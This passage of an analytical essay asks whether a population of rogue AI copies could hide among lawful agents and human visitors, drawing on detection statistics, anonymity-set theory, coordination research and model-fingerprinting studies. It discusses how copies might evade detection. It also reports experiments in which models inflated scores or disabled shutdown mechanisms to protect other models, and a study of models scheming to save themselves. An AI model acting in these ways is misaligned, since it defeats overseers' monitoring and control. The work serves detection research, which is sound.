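So far the crowd has consisted of visitors who differ from the copies. The argument that copies can hide starts with a crowd that includes lawful AI agents, some of which run on the same model as the copies.

Rare events cause trouble for detectors even when nothing resembles them. Axelsson imagines a small computer installation that produces a million log entries a day, about twenty of which come from real intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, because there are so many harmless entries that a tiny fraction of them outnumbers all the intrusions. Ignoring how rare the intrusions are is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson takes studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills to suggest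 that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

The same arithmetic applies to AI copies. Suppose 1,000 of a website's million sessions belong to rogue copies. The website uses a detector that catches 95% of AI-driven sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of people.

| | No lawful AI sessions | 100,000 lawful AI sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue sessions flagged | 950 | 950 |
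| Lawful AI sessions flagged | 0 | 95,000 |
| People wrongly flagged | 999 | 899 |
| Share of flags that are rogue | 49% | 1% |

A better detector would solve the problem in the first column. If it wrongly flagged only 1 person in 100,000, about 99% of its flags would be rogue sessions. This would not help in the second column, because the 95,000 lawful sessions flagged there are correctly identified as AI-driven. Even a detector with no misses and no false alarms on humans would flag 101,000 sessions, of which only about 1% would be rogue.

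Waiting for more evidence doesn't help either. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for security teams, which waste effort if they act on every signal and make their detector useless if they ignore the signals. Suppose the website acts only after a visitor has been flagged in two separate sessions. If the errors are independent, only about one person in a million would be wrongly flagged twice, so almost all the false alarms about people would disappear. But the lawful agents would be flagged again as reliably as the rogue ones, so the rogue share would stay near 1%.

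Pooled detection has the same problem, but worse. If the 100,000 lawful sessions run on the same model as the rogue ones, they share the same quirks. With ρ = 0.05, the lawful sessions alone raise the variance ratio to about 501, and adding 1,000 rogue copies raises it to about 511. An observer would see overwhelming evidence of a homogeneous population with or without the rogue copies. To detect them, the observer would have to notice a 2% difference against a background that changes from hour to hour.

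The detector still narrows the search roughly tenfold, because rogue sessions make up 0.1% of all sessions but about 1% of flagged ones. It would not narrow the search for 1,000 organised people who click for themselves. In this example, the copies have fewer sessions to hide among than human conspirators do, and they would lose that disadvantage only if lawful AI sessions became about as common as human ones. The proportion of lawful AI sessions now varies greatly between sites.

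### Common models and rare ones

Research on anonymous communication calls the group that provides this kind of cover an "anonymity set". Dingledine and Mathewson, developers of Tor, used the term in *Anonymity Loves Company* (2006) for everyone who, as far as an observer can tell, might be responsible for some activity. Tor relays its users' internet traffic through several servers so that an observer can't easily connect a user with the websites they visit. An observer may know that Alice, Bob and Carol all use the network, but should not be able to work out which of them is talking to Dave. Every new user enlarges the set and so protects the existing users, even if they never communicate with each other.

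The protection depends on users looking alike. If Alice's messages look completely unlike everyone else's, an observer can treat her as though she were on a separate network. Dingledine and Mathewson describe an older anonymous email system that let its users choose among many encryption methods. Users with uncommon preferences stood out and got little privacy. An organisation also can't protect itself by building an anonymity network only for its own staff, because every connection from the network would obviously belong to the organisation.

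Applied to AI copies, this separates two effects of homogeneity. Sameness makes the group easy to recognise, but it also makes the members hard to tell apart, since the same signature fits every one of them. Which effect matters depends on who else has the signature. If m rogue copies and L lawful copies look identical to the observer, the chance that a given copy is rogue is

m / (m + L)

If a site has 1,000 rogue copies of a popular model and 100,000 lawful ones, the chance that any given copy is rogue is about 1%. If the model is rare and has only 50 lawful copies there, the chance is 95%, so recognising the model is almost enough to identify a rogue copy. No lawful copy of an unreleased model should be visiting public websites unless its developer sends it out, so a single reliable match would be alarming.

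Homogeneity therefore helps a rogue copy hide when many people lawfully use its model, but makes it easier to detect when few people do. Rogue copies also lose cover as they multiply, unless the number of lawful copies grows too. If the rogue population grew from 1,000 to 100,000 while the number of lawful copies stayed at 100,000, half of the copies on the site would be rogue.

A rare model exposes its copies only if somebody can recognise it. An observer who has never seen its signature might notice an unfamiliar cluster, or might mistake the model for a popular one it was developed from. Copies of a popular model may still stand out if they run in an unusual harness. Signatures carry over poorly between harnesses, so these copies may have far fewer lookalikes than the model's total number of users would suggest.

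An anonymity set also offers its full protection only when all its members are equally plausible. Dingledine and Mathewson note that, in a set of three people, Alice is much less anonymous if an observer is 98% sure of her than if the observer suspects all three equally. Lawful copies do many different tasks for many different customers. Rogue copies with one aim would have the same weights but more similar tasks, and an observer who can see the tasks could use them to shrink the set. The argument from cover therefore depends, like the argument from variation, on how much a shared aim reveals.

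### Sameness and variation pull in opposite directions

A rogue population could hide by behaving like lawful copies and by varying its own behavior, but these methods conflict to some extent. Variation that makes its sessions harder to link could also make them unlike any lawful session, much as an unusual choice of encryption exposed users of the old email system. Variation is safe only if each variant still resembles many legitimate visitors.

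The copies could instead try to hide in the human crowd, which in the example is about nine times as large as the lawful AI crowd. They would need to imitate people well on every feature the observer measures, and to differ from each other as much as people do. If they failed, they could be worse off than if they had looked like ordinary AI agents. A lawful shopping assistant often has little reason to pretend to be human, so an agent caught in disguise belongs to a much smaller and more suspicious group. That group is less suspicious if many lawful agents also disguise themselves, for example because websites would otherwise block them.

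## What gives a group of humans away

Research on coordinated social media accounts only partly supports what both sides of the argument often assume, which is that organised people leave a good deal of common pattern and unrelated people leave little. Unrelated people can look organised, and some real operations leave few signs in their accounts' activity.

### Shared behaviour

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, link two Twitter accounts if they have an improbable amount of behaviour in common, then look for groups of linked accounts. They assume that authentic users act more or less independently. In one of their five case studies, from the months around the 2018 US midterm elections, they linked accounts that used the same five or more hashtags in the same order on the same day. They found 617 daily instances of coordination involving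 1,809 accounts.

The largest group on one of those days had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. Its users shared a cause but may never have been in contact, so the software probably gave them away. Pacheco and colleagues could also check three of their case studies with a tool that scores how automated an account seems. In two of them, most of the coordinated accounts had scores typical of humans.

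Active people overlap by chance, so it is risky to assume that independent accounts will look different. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, measured how similar two accounts' hashtags would be if chance decided who used which hashtags, while each account's activity and each hashtag's popularity stayed the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical similarity was about 0.2 for two accounts that had each used hashtags ten times, and above 0.9 for two accounts with 500 uses each. A detector that flags every pair above a fixed similarity would therefore mostly find very active users.

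Their own method measures how surprising each pair's similarity is, given how active the two accounts are. It does this separately for retweets, hashtags and links, then multiplies the results across all three and all of an account's partners. They tested it on nine operations that Twitter had attributed to state actors, mixed with ordinary accounts that discussed related topics at the time. The best version had an average AUROC of about 0.75, where guessing would score 0.5. It separated one Venezuelan operation almost perfectly and scored 0.97 on a Cuban one, but only about 0.6 on two of the Iranian ones. On another Iranian operation it scored 0.34, so the ordinary accounts usually looked more coordinated than the operation's.

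These scores leave out the quietest accounts. The method only covers accounts with at least ten suitable posts and enough items that other accounts also used. Only about half of the operations' 9,800 accounts met these requirements. The proportion falls to about a third without the United Arab Emirates operation, which left unusually many traces.

*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) explains why finding a tight cluster proves little. In 26 labelled operations, its search methods nearly always returned a group significantly more synchronised than chance, whether or not that group was the operation. The paper also shows that if four kinds of behaviour carry equally strong and independent signals, an observer who combines them can detect a group with half the signal that one kind alone would require.

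A definition of chance can also lead researchers to discard good evidence. Iannucci and colleagues compare four definitions, one of which keeps each account's usual hours of activity so that two people in one time zone don't look synchronised just because they sleep at the same time. The same correction would also discount the shared hours of paid commenters working the same shift, which are evidence of coordination.

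There is some evidence that operations staffed by people are harder to find than networks of AI bots. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compares 1,140 coordinated AI bots with the same number of real users. Individual bots could look normal, but they behaved very much like each other. Accounts in some state campaigns, including one from Venezuela and one from Uganda, differed less from ordinary accounts than the bots did, and the researchers note that some campaigns employ real people. This fits the claim that copies are easier to detect, but the campaigns also differed from the bot network in purpose and management, so identical software may not be the reason.

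All these tests rely on operations that somebody had already caught. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), which combines five kinds of similarity to separate operation accounts from ordinary ones, warns that Twitter never made clear how it identified the operation accounts. The tests are partly circular if Twitter looked for similar behaviour, and more impressive if it relied on private information such as login records. Either way, they leave out the operations that Twitter missed.

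### Traces outside the posts

Organised people also leave evidence in offices, bank accounts and private messages. One of the best-documented examples is the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 US presidential election. According to a US indictment of February 2018, the IRA employed hundreds of people, and the wider project it belonged to had a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million by September 2016. No court has tested these claims at trial.

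The indictment contains examples of almost every trace a human operation can leave. Managers split the writers into day and night shifts to match American time zones and circulated lists of American holidays, since working Russian hours might have exposed them. They also reviewed the writers' output and told the person running one Facebook group to criticise Hillary Clinton more. Instructions like this make different writers' posts more alike. Two employees travelled around the United States in 2014 to gather information, and staff used stolen American identities to open payment accounts. In 2017, one employee emailed a relative that the FBI had discovered the work and that she was busy covering tracks.

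The IRA also had an informer, Lyudmila Savchuk, who took a job there in early 2015 and passed internal material to journalists. A website with access only to the posts would have had none of this evidence. *Beyond Content* (2026) attempts to distinguish IRA accounts on Reddit from ordinary users without such evidence, using the sequence of each account's public actions.

### How often people talk

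Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. Suppose that each of N conspirators has the same small probability p of leaking in any year, independently of the others, and that one leak exposes everything. The probability that at least one of them leaks in a year is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Grimes treats this number as a constant rate of exposure, so the probability that the secret is out after t years is

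L(t) = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ])

Grimes estimated p from three exposed cases: the PRISM surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Tuskegee experiment, which left Black men with syphilis untreated, and a scandal over unsound forensic evidence at the FBI. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 NSA staff over six years, which gives p = 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four leaks a year for every million conspirators. The FBI case gives a rate 60 times as high. He used the PRISM figure, the lowest of the three, to be generous to the conspirators.

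His best-known example is the belief that NASA faked the moon landings. If 411,000 people, NASA's peak employment, had shared the secret, the annual rate of exposure would be about 0.81, and the probability of exposure would reach 95% after 3.68 years.

The data are the weakest part of the model. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes could use only conspiracies that failed, since nobody can count those that are still secret. This would make p too high. Grimes acknowledges the possible bias but thinks his other choices more than compensate for it.

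The PRISM headcount distorts the estimate in the other direction. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, points out that PRISM may have involved only hundreds of people, or even tens. If 300 people knew, p would be 100 times as high. Counting everybody at NASA as a conspirator has the opposite effect in the moon-landing example. Hagen suggests that a few hundred people might have been able to reveal the truth. With 300 conspirators and Grimes's own value of p, the 3.68 years become more than 2,400.

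Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith, who noticed that none of the three people who exposed these cases was a conspirator. Edward Snowden, for instance, discovered the surveillance and objected to it. Hagen adds that all three worked inside the institutions concerned, so Grimes can still call them insiders. But then the danger to a secret comes from everyone close enough to notice it, which a count of conspirators doesn't measure.

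Grimes's curves for shrinking groups were also mathematically impossible, because they showed the probability that a secret had already come out falling over time. A reader, nmrqip (2016), demonstrated this on the journal's website in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Grimes accepted the point, and the journal's editor replied that the results for groups of constant size were unaffected. Grimes (2021) corrected the formula in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* by adding up the leak rate over time.

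The 2016 formula allows at most one expected leak a year, however large the group, because 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ can't exceed 1. The 2021 paper uses weeks instead of years, which raises the limit to one a week. For a plot involving 886,640 drug company employees, it gives a 95% chance of exposure after 45 weeks, whereas the 2016 formula gives about 160 weeks. The choice of time unit shouldn't matter this much, although it makes little difference for groups of a few thousand.

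For a thousand organised people, Grimes's lowest rate implies a 0.4% chance of a leak within a year and his highest about 20%. Over a month, the range is 0.03% to 1.8%. The model is too crude for these figures to be reliable, but they suggest that informers threaten long operations much more than short ones. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, points out that a conspiracy needs to stay secret only until it has achieved its purpose.

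### What copies can do without

The table sets a thousand organised people beside a thousand copies that have no human staff.

| Source of exposure | Organised people | Copies | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Anyone who refuses to join can report the offer | Starting another copy requires no persuasion | Follows from what a copy is |
| Pay | Wages leave financial records | No wages, but computing power costs money unless the copies steal it | The need is certain; how visible it would be is supposition |
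| Hours and travel | Shifts, sleep, holidays, journeys | None needed, though constant activity is itself unusual | Documented for the IRA; follows from how copies run |
| Communication | Instructions and private messages | Messages, or similar choices without any messages | Documented for the IRA; supposition for copies that avoid messages |
| Accounts and network access | Volunteers have their own; a troll farm has to obtain them | The copies have to obtain all of them | The need is certain; how visible it would be is supposition |
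| Errors | Mostly different from person to person | Tend to coincide | Depends on measurements of particular models |
| Informers | Real cases, but a disputed rate | Perhaps none | Supposition |

Most of the copies' advantages in avoiding detection lie away from the website. A detective investigating them has no disgruntled employee, payroll or plane ticket to use as evidence. A website operator never had that evidence, so the operator loses very little and may gain from the errors the copies have in common. The copies' accounts and internet connections could also reveal them, because a thousand copies may have to get these from a few suppliers, whereas human volunteers post from their own homes. A troll farm has the same problem as the copies.

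The comparison changes if people run the copies. A company that directs a thousand copies still has staff, bills and potential informers, though far fewer than if people did the same work.

### Would copies report one another?

In Grimes's formula, large groups are fragile because each member decides separately. If each of a thousand people had an independent 1% chance of reporting the group, the chance of at least one report would be 99.996%. Now suppose a thousand copies respond identically, and there is a 1% chance that their training has left them inclined to report. Either they all report or none does, so the chance of a report is 1% however many copies there are.

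Real copies would fall somewhere between these extremes, because identical copies don't always respond alike. If each copy independently had a 1% chance of reporting, a thousand copies would be as likely to produce a leak as a thousand people with the same odds.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes experiments that bear on this indirectly. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven leading models tasks at a fictional company, such as grading another model or managing the files that held its weights. Doing the task properly would have led to the other model's shutdown. Nobody told the models to prevent this, but all seven sometimes did, for example by inflating scores or disabling the shutdown mechanism. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a record of good cooperation with the other model.

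Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models do this. Possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training data and an overextended idea of harm. Kahn also reports a Google DeepMind study in which models schemed to save themselves, but the behaviour almost disappeared when the instructions no longer stressed how important the goal was. Song says her instructions contained no such language, so the DeepMind result may not apply to her study, but it shows how much such findings can depend on the set-up.

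A model that protects another from shutdown might still report it for fraud or for taking part in a hostile operation. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 also protected other models openly, refusing tasks that would have caused a shutdown and arguing its case to the user, which would have alerted anyone trying to find the group. The experiments therefore weaken the assumption that AI agents will reliably police each other, but they don't show that no copy would inform on the others.

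A copy that did inform on the others might provide less information than a human informer, since it could describe only what was in its instructions and memory. But investigators could also study its habits, which the other copies share.

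## How alike copies of one model are, as measured

Copies with identical weights can still behave differently because of chance and context. Some researchers measure how alike they are by comparing the ideas, wording or mistakes in texts from language models. Others send AI agents to a website and record every click and keystroke. Text comes mainly from the model, but an agent's actions also depend on the harness that carries them out, so the two kinds of evidence have to be interpreted differently.

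### One question, fifty answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used 100 questions from real conversations with chatbots. Each question had many possible good answers, and every model answered it 50 times, with settings that allowed plenty of randomness. This is much like asking 50 copies of a model the same question once each.

To compare the answers, the researchers turned each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. If a and b are the lists for two answers, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

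similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Texts with nearly the same meaning score close to 1. The researchers averaged the similarity over all 1,225 pairs among the 50 answers. For the 25 models they describe in detail, this average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection, mostly to different questions, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Much of this gap arises because the answers respond to the same question. Two people describing the same phone case will also both mention phones, cases and colours. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a stricter comparison, pairing answers that respond to the same question with different ideas. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% exceeded 0.8. Same-question answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 roughly two to three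 times as often. Models seem to repeat ideas, but much less than a comparison with random pairs suggests.

The best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues found that the answers formed two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues put the request to 15 newer models, 50 times each, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. The rest were more varied than the two clusters suggest, although five of the models produced most of the variety by offering several metaphors at once. Of the twelve topics they tried, time was among those with the least varied answers. They could make answers more varied by changing the instructions, so the figures describe how models behave by default.

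Neither study asked people the same questions, which makes the results hard to apply to detection. If half of all people would also choose a river, the difference of about 30 percentage points would let an observer tell a hundred copies from a hundred people with a combined error below about 1%, assuming the answers were independent. If people chose a river as often as the models did, the observer could not use this habit to tell them apart, however many answers were collected. The comparison is old, so people may well choose it often.

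Random pairs score low because copies with different tasks are, in effect, answering different questions, so their texts look unrelated on this measure even though their weights are identical. An observer who compares meanings will find copies that have the same instruction, but will also find people who happen to be discussing the same thing.

### Wording that gives the model away

Habits of wording carry over better from one subject to another. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time on texts it had not seen, compared with 20% for guessing.

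The researchers traced the differences to how often each model uses particular words. But the classifier could still recognise the source after another language model had rewritten, translated or summarised the text, which suggests that some of the differences lie in the content as well. This is good evidence that one model's outputs share recognisable features. All five candidates were AI models, so the study didn't test whether the classifier could tell AI from people. It would have labelled a person whose writing resembled Claude's as Claude.

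It may seem odd that models can give such similar answers and still be so easy to tell apart. *Machine individuality* (2026) shows how both can be true. Its researchers had ten models rate words on 14 scales and split each rating into parts. Apart from a constant, the rating that model j gives to word i on occasion k is

rating = τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

Here τᵢ is the part of word i's rating that the models share, and βⱼ is model j's tendency to rate everything high or low. ιᵢⱼ is the part specific to that model and that word, and εᵢⱼₖ is random variation between occasions. Two copies of a model share the first three terms and differ only in the last.

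The agreement between models, τᵢ, accounted for 32.1% of the variation. Each model's deviations from the others were also consistent, in that its deviations on one scale were the best predictor of its deviations on the other scales. The paper also compares the models with people, which the work on metaphors does not. The models' ratings correlated only moderately with human ones, at 0.48 to 0.67 on average. The models therefore share some rating tendencies that people don't have, and each has further tendencies of its own. But rating single words is very different from writing forum posts, so we can't assume these percentages apply to a population of copies online.

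### Mistakes in common

Shared mistakes might be a better sign of a common source than shared correct answers, since anyone competent can get an answer right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the mistakes of 349 models in one collection of test results, 71 in another, and 20 in a task of rating job applicants' résumés. The main finding was that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer roughly 60% of the time, according to *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute.

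Whether 60% is high depends on how many wrong answers each question offers. Two models that each picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time if there were three wrong options, and a ninth of the time if there were nine. Some pairs agreed far more often than that. Two models from Meta, one of them built on a close relative of the other, agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87%, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes.

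Models can agree on a wrong answer because the test itself is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 test questions that all 37 of its models had answered incorrectly. Each question had nine wrong options, so if the models had picked among them at random, about 23% would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from 23% to 100%. On one question, all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and on six others, 36 of them did. Some of this agreement turned out to reflect flaws in the test. On those questions, a well-informed person might have given the same "wrong" answer, so an observer who treated it as a sign of AI would have been misled.

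These studies compare different models, not copies of the same one. Copies share everything that related models share, and more, so their mistakes probably coincide at least as often, apart from the effects of chance. Gradient Institute points out that when companies use several AI agents to check each other's work, adding more agents doesn't help catch a flaw that all of them have. Copies that checked each other for telltale habits would have the same problem.

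### When different models resemble each other

Jiang and colleagues also compared answers from different models. The average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so an answer from another company's model was often nearly as similar as a second answer from the same model. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used several identical phrases to advertise a phone case. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

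This likeness helps an observer who only wants to spot AI. If most models share a habit that people lack, that habit can expose copies of a model the observer has never studied.

On a website that allows AI agents, the same likeness is a problem because a habit that many models share can't separate a rogue population from lawful agents that run on other models. To rule out those other models, the observer needs the finer differences in wording that Sun and colleagues found.

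### A thousand sessions per agent

The browsing experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to a population of copies. Seven agents each completed 1,000 trials, divided among booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum, while 56 students did each task three times. A script on the page measured 50 features of behaviour, such as the time between keystrokes and the distance of each scroll.

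A person watching the screen could have noticed differences between the agents and the students. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while the students moved the mouse across the page. Several agents entered a whole text at once instead of typing it.

The students also varied more than any agent in the time between their keystrokes and in how long they scrolled. The exception was scrolling distance, for which Manus, Skyvern and ChatGPT Agent did not vary less than the students. Because the students had the same tasks as the agents, a difference in aims can't explain their greater variety. This is some of the best available evidence that copies resemble each other more than people do, even when they have the same tasks, although the students were not an organised group.

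Some of the agents' uniformity came from the computers. The students used their own machines, which produced 57 different sets of browser attributes. Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, produced a single set in all its trials, but the researchers ran it on only one type of system and used three computers for all their local tests. Copies running on many different machines would look less uniform, and people using identical machines might look as uniform as the agents did.

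The software around the model explains other habits. Two of the agents, Skyvern and Browser Use, are open source, so the researchers could compare their measurements with the code. When Skyvern enters a long text, it inserts most of it at once and types the last 20 characters with a ten-millisecond pause between them. This pattern would stay the same whichever model made the decisions, because Skyvern's code specifies it.

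The classifier detected all seven agents, whereas Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked only one. That comparison favours the classifier, because it had trained on the same seven agents on the same website. Its accuracy took about three minutes to level off when it used behaviour alone, and most agents had finished their task by then. Adding browser attributes cut that time to about one minute.

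The human sample was too small to show how many people the classifier would wrongly flag on a busy website. Wang and colleagues tested it on a fifth of their data, which included only about 109 human sessions. It made no mistakes when it used both browser attributes and behaviour. But a detector that wrongly flagged 2.7% of human sessions would still have a 5% chance of making no errors in 109 independent sessions, and it would produce 27,000 false alarms on a site with a million human visits. The uncertainty is larger still because each student took part several times and the classifier had probably trained on other sessions by the same people.

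### Separating the model from the harness

Each of the seven agents was a complete product, so the experiment can't show how much of an agent's signature came from its model's weights. Lugoloobi and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same harness for all 14 models. Each model worked through 1,050 tasks, which involved either answering questions using Wikipedia or finding products on Amazon, and the researchers condensed its recorded actions into 41 features.

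Averaged over all 14 models, the F1 score was between 0.73 and 0.79 depending on the set of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The highest score for a single model was 96%, for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite on one set of Wikipedia questions, and the lowest was 45%, for a small model on one of the shopping sets. Since the harness was the same throughout, these differences must come from the models or how their providers run them.

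More capable models were neither easier nor harder to recognise. The number of candidate models mattered much more. On one set of Wikipedia questions, the average F1 score was 0.97 when the classifier chose between two models and 0.78 when it chose among 14. Websites may receive visits from many more than 14 models.

The researchers then changed one condition at a time between training and testing. The table gives the average F1 score for each change.

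| What changed after training | Average F1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.73–0.79 | 0.07 |
| The software that runs the model on the server | 0.83–0.84 | 0.33 |
| The set of tasks, on the same website | 0.41–0.56 | 0.07 |
| The website | 0.26–0.30 | 0.07 |
| The harness | 0.10–0.21 | 0.17 |

Guessing is right more often in the server software tests because they covered only three models, while the harness tests covered six. Even so, changing the harness removed nearly all of the classifier's advantage over guessing, but changing the server software left most of it.

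A model's signature can be specific to one set of questions. Qwen3.5-27B was among the easiest models to recognise on the second set of Wikipedia questions, with an F1 score of 97%. But when the same type of classifier was trained on the first set and tested on the second, the score fell below 2%, even though the website, harness and weights were the same.

Training the classifier on both sets of tasks from a website brought its average F1 score back to between 0.71 and 0.81, and training it on both harnesses had a similar effect. The model evidently leaves recognisable but different traces in each harness. An investigator who captured one copy would therefore have to run it in many harnesses and on many tasks before using its signature to detect the rest of the population. Much of the signature was in the pauses between actions, and adding random delays weakened a classifier until the researchers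 retrained it.

The classifier was less reliable with models it had not been trained on. The researchers left out one model at a time and tested whether the classifier could identify that model's sessions as unfamiliar. The AUROC was above 0.6 for most models, where 0.5 is guessing. It reached 0.84 for GPT-5.4 on one set of tasks but fell as low as 0.38 for Seed-2.0-Lite, which means the classifier tended to rate that model's sessions as more familiar than those of models it had been trained on. Seed-2.0-Lite was also the model the classifier recognised best when it had examples, so a signature that is obvious to an observer with examples of a model can be useless to one who has never encountered it.

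### One model in three harnesses

Kang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini in three harnesses: AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern. They also tested the browsing agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and ran each of the six agents 30 times. For comparison, they recruited 30 people and ran three conventional web crawlers, which are programs that collect pages automatically. The agents and people visited seven pages with small tests, such as a quiz and a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel.

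Skyvern, AutoGen and Browser Use ran on the same model, but of the three, only Skyvern skipped the last page in all 30 runs. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the hidden button. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran on different models, but they also skipped the last page every time. The researchers attribute this to planning, since Skyvern and these three agents list the pages before they start, while AutoGen and Browser Use decide one step at a time.

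Group detection relies on regularities such as an omission that occurs in 30 out of 30 runs. This omission would be good evidence that agents work in the same way, but poor evidence that they have the same weights. An observer who used it to link sessions would group four different agents together and leave out two that shared a model with one of the four.

The classifier identified all the agents and people correctly from 108 features of behaviour. It was right 86% of the time when it used only the timing of requests, 82% with only the web request headers, and 77% with only the technical details of the encrypted connection. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI looked so similar in their headers and connection details that the classifier never correctly identified Google's from either kind of evidence. An observer who couldn't see behaviour on the page could easily mistake the three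 for one population.

The human side of this experiment was also artificial, because all 30 participants used the researchers' laptop to protect their privacy. Their connections therefore looked much more alike than those of ordinary visitors would. When the researchers removed the features most closely tied to the device or network, the F1 score for recognising people from their connections fell from 0.97 to 0.84. The perfect result for behaviour doesn't depend on the laptop in the same way, but it is based on only 30 human sessions. A detector that wrongly flagged 9.5% of people would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 30.

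Kang and colleagues list as a limitation that their method would treat two agents as one if they had the same underlying system and made decisions the same way. Someone trying to find a homogeneous population would want this, because all the copies would fall into one category. Lawful copies in the same harness would also fall into that category.

### From recognised sessions to a correlation

These browsing experiments classify one session at a time, with agents the classifier was trained on, in tasks the researchers chose. The argument for group detection depends on the correlation between copies that pursue different goals. None of the three experiments reports this correlation, but researchers could measure it.

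Researchers would run many models in the same harness, with many copies of each, and give every copy its own task. For any feature, let B be the variance between the averages of the different models and W the variance between copies of one model. The correlation between two copies of the same model is then

ρ = B / (B + W)

If B is 1 and W is 4, the correlation is 0.2. Giving the copies more varied tasks would increase W, because a copy types and scrolls differently when it books flights than when it reads a forum. If W rose to 19, the correlation would fall to 0.05. These numbers are invented, but Lugoloobi and colleagues got poor results on unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that the effect is real. So correlations measured when every copy has the same task would probably be too high for a population that divides its work.

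Running every model in the same harness would isolate the effect of the weights. If each model had its own harness, as most of the commercial agents do, B would include the differences between harnesses and ρ would be larger. The larger ρ is relevant to a population that uses a single harness, but it would be misleading for one that uses several.

To make the same measurement for organised people, a study could recruit several teams of paid commenters and treat each team as a "model" in the formula. Without that measurement, the experiments can show that copies are more alike than students who work separately, but not that they are more alike than troll farm staff.

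### Copies that influence each other

The copies in these experiments worked alone. Copies that communicate could become more alike than their weights alone would make them. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), by Ariel Flint, Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues, examines how this effect depends on the number of copies. *PNAS* published the study in August 2026, and Quadir describes it for City St George's, University of London.

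The researchers used the naming game, a standard model of how groups settle on conventions. Two agents meet at random, each picks a word from a shared list, and both receive a reward if they pick the same one. Each agent's memory contains only its own recent encounters, and it has no information that it belongs to a group. Each population consisted of copies of a single model, and sizes ranged from two agents to a million. The researchers tested four models with pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as "her" and "his".

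Larger populations were more predictable for every model and pair of words. Above a critical size, the population settled on the same word almost every time. That size was as small as two agents in some cases and around ten thousand in others, so a population of a thousand copies could be above or below it.

The copies often settled on a choice they did not prefer individually. On their own, agents from all four models had almost no preference between "her" and "his", but populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while those of GPT and Llama agents settled on "his". In another test, individual Llama agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more preferred "gay".

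This complicates the idea that studying one captured copy reveals how all the others behave. Someone who studied a single Llama agent would have predicted the wrong word for the group. An investigator could run many instances of the captured copy together, but would need to know roughly how large the population was and how its members communicated.

The outcome also depends on the starting conditions. The researchers' mathematical theory groups the starting conditions of very large populations into "basins of attraction", sets that lead to the same outcome. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports a related result for groups of 20 to 500 agents choosing between opposing opinions. As the groups grew, the majority's influence stayed the same or became slightly stronger, while the agents' own bias tended to weaken. Two large populations of the same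 model might therefore reach opposite conclusions if they started with different majority opinions.

This kind of convergence would help identify copies only if human groups behaved differently. People also settle on common words, and researchers developed the naming game partly to explain how. Copies that settled on an ordinary expression would look much like an online community with its own slang. They could be easy to recognise if they chose something no human group would, but the experiments didn't compare the models' choices with people's. The agents also earned rewards for agreeing, whereas copies doing real work might have little reason to agree.

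## Whether copies can vary their behaviour enough to pass as unrelated

The copies in most of these experiments had no reason to behave differently from each other. Copies trying to avoid detection would have one, so they might look less alike than the measurements suggest. How much they would need to vary depends mainly on how many there are.

### The square-root rule

The bound on an observer's errors, exp(−nd²/2), depends only on the product nd², where n is the number of accounts and d is the deviation. If n grows a hundredfold, d must shrink tenfold to keep the bound the same. The shared push √ρ in the correlation model follows the same rule.

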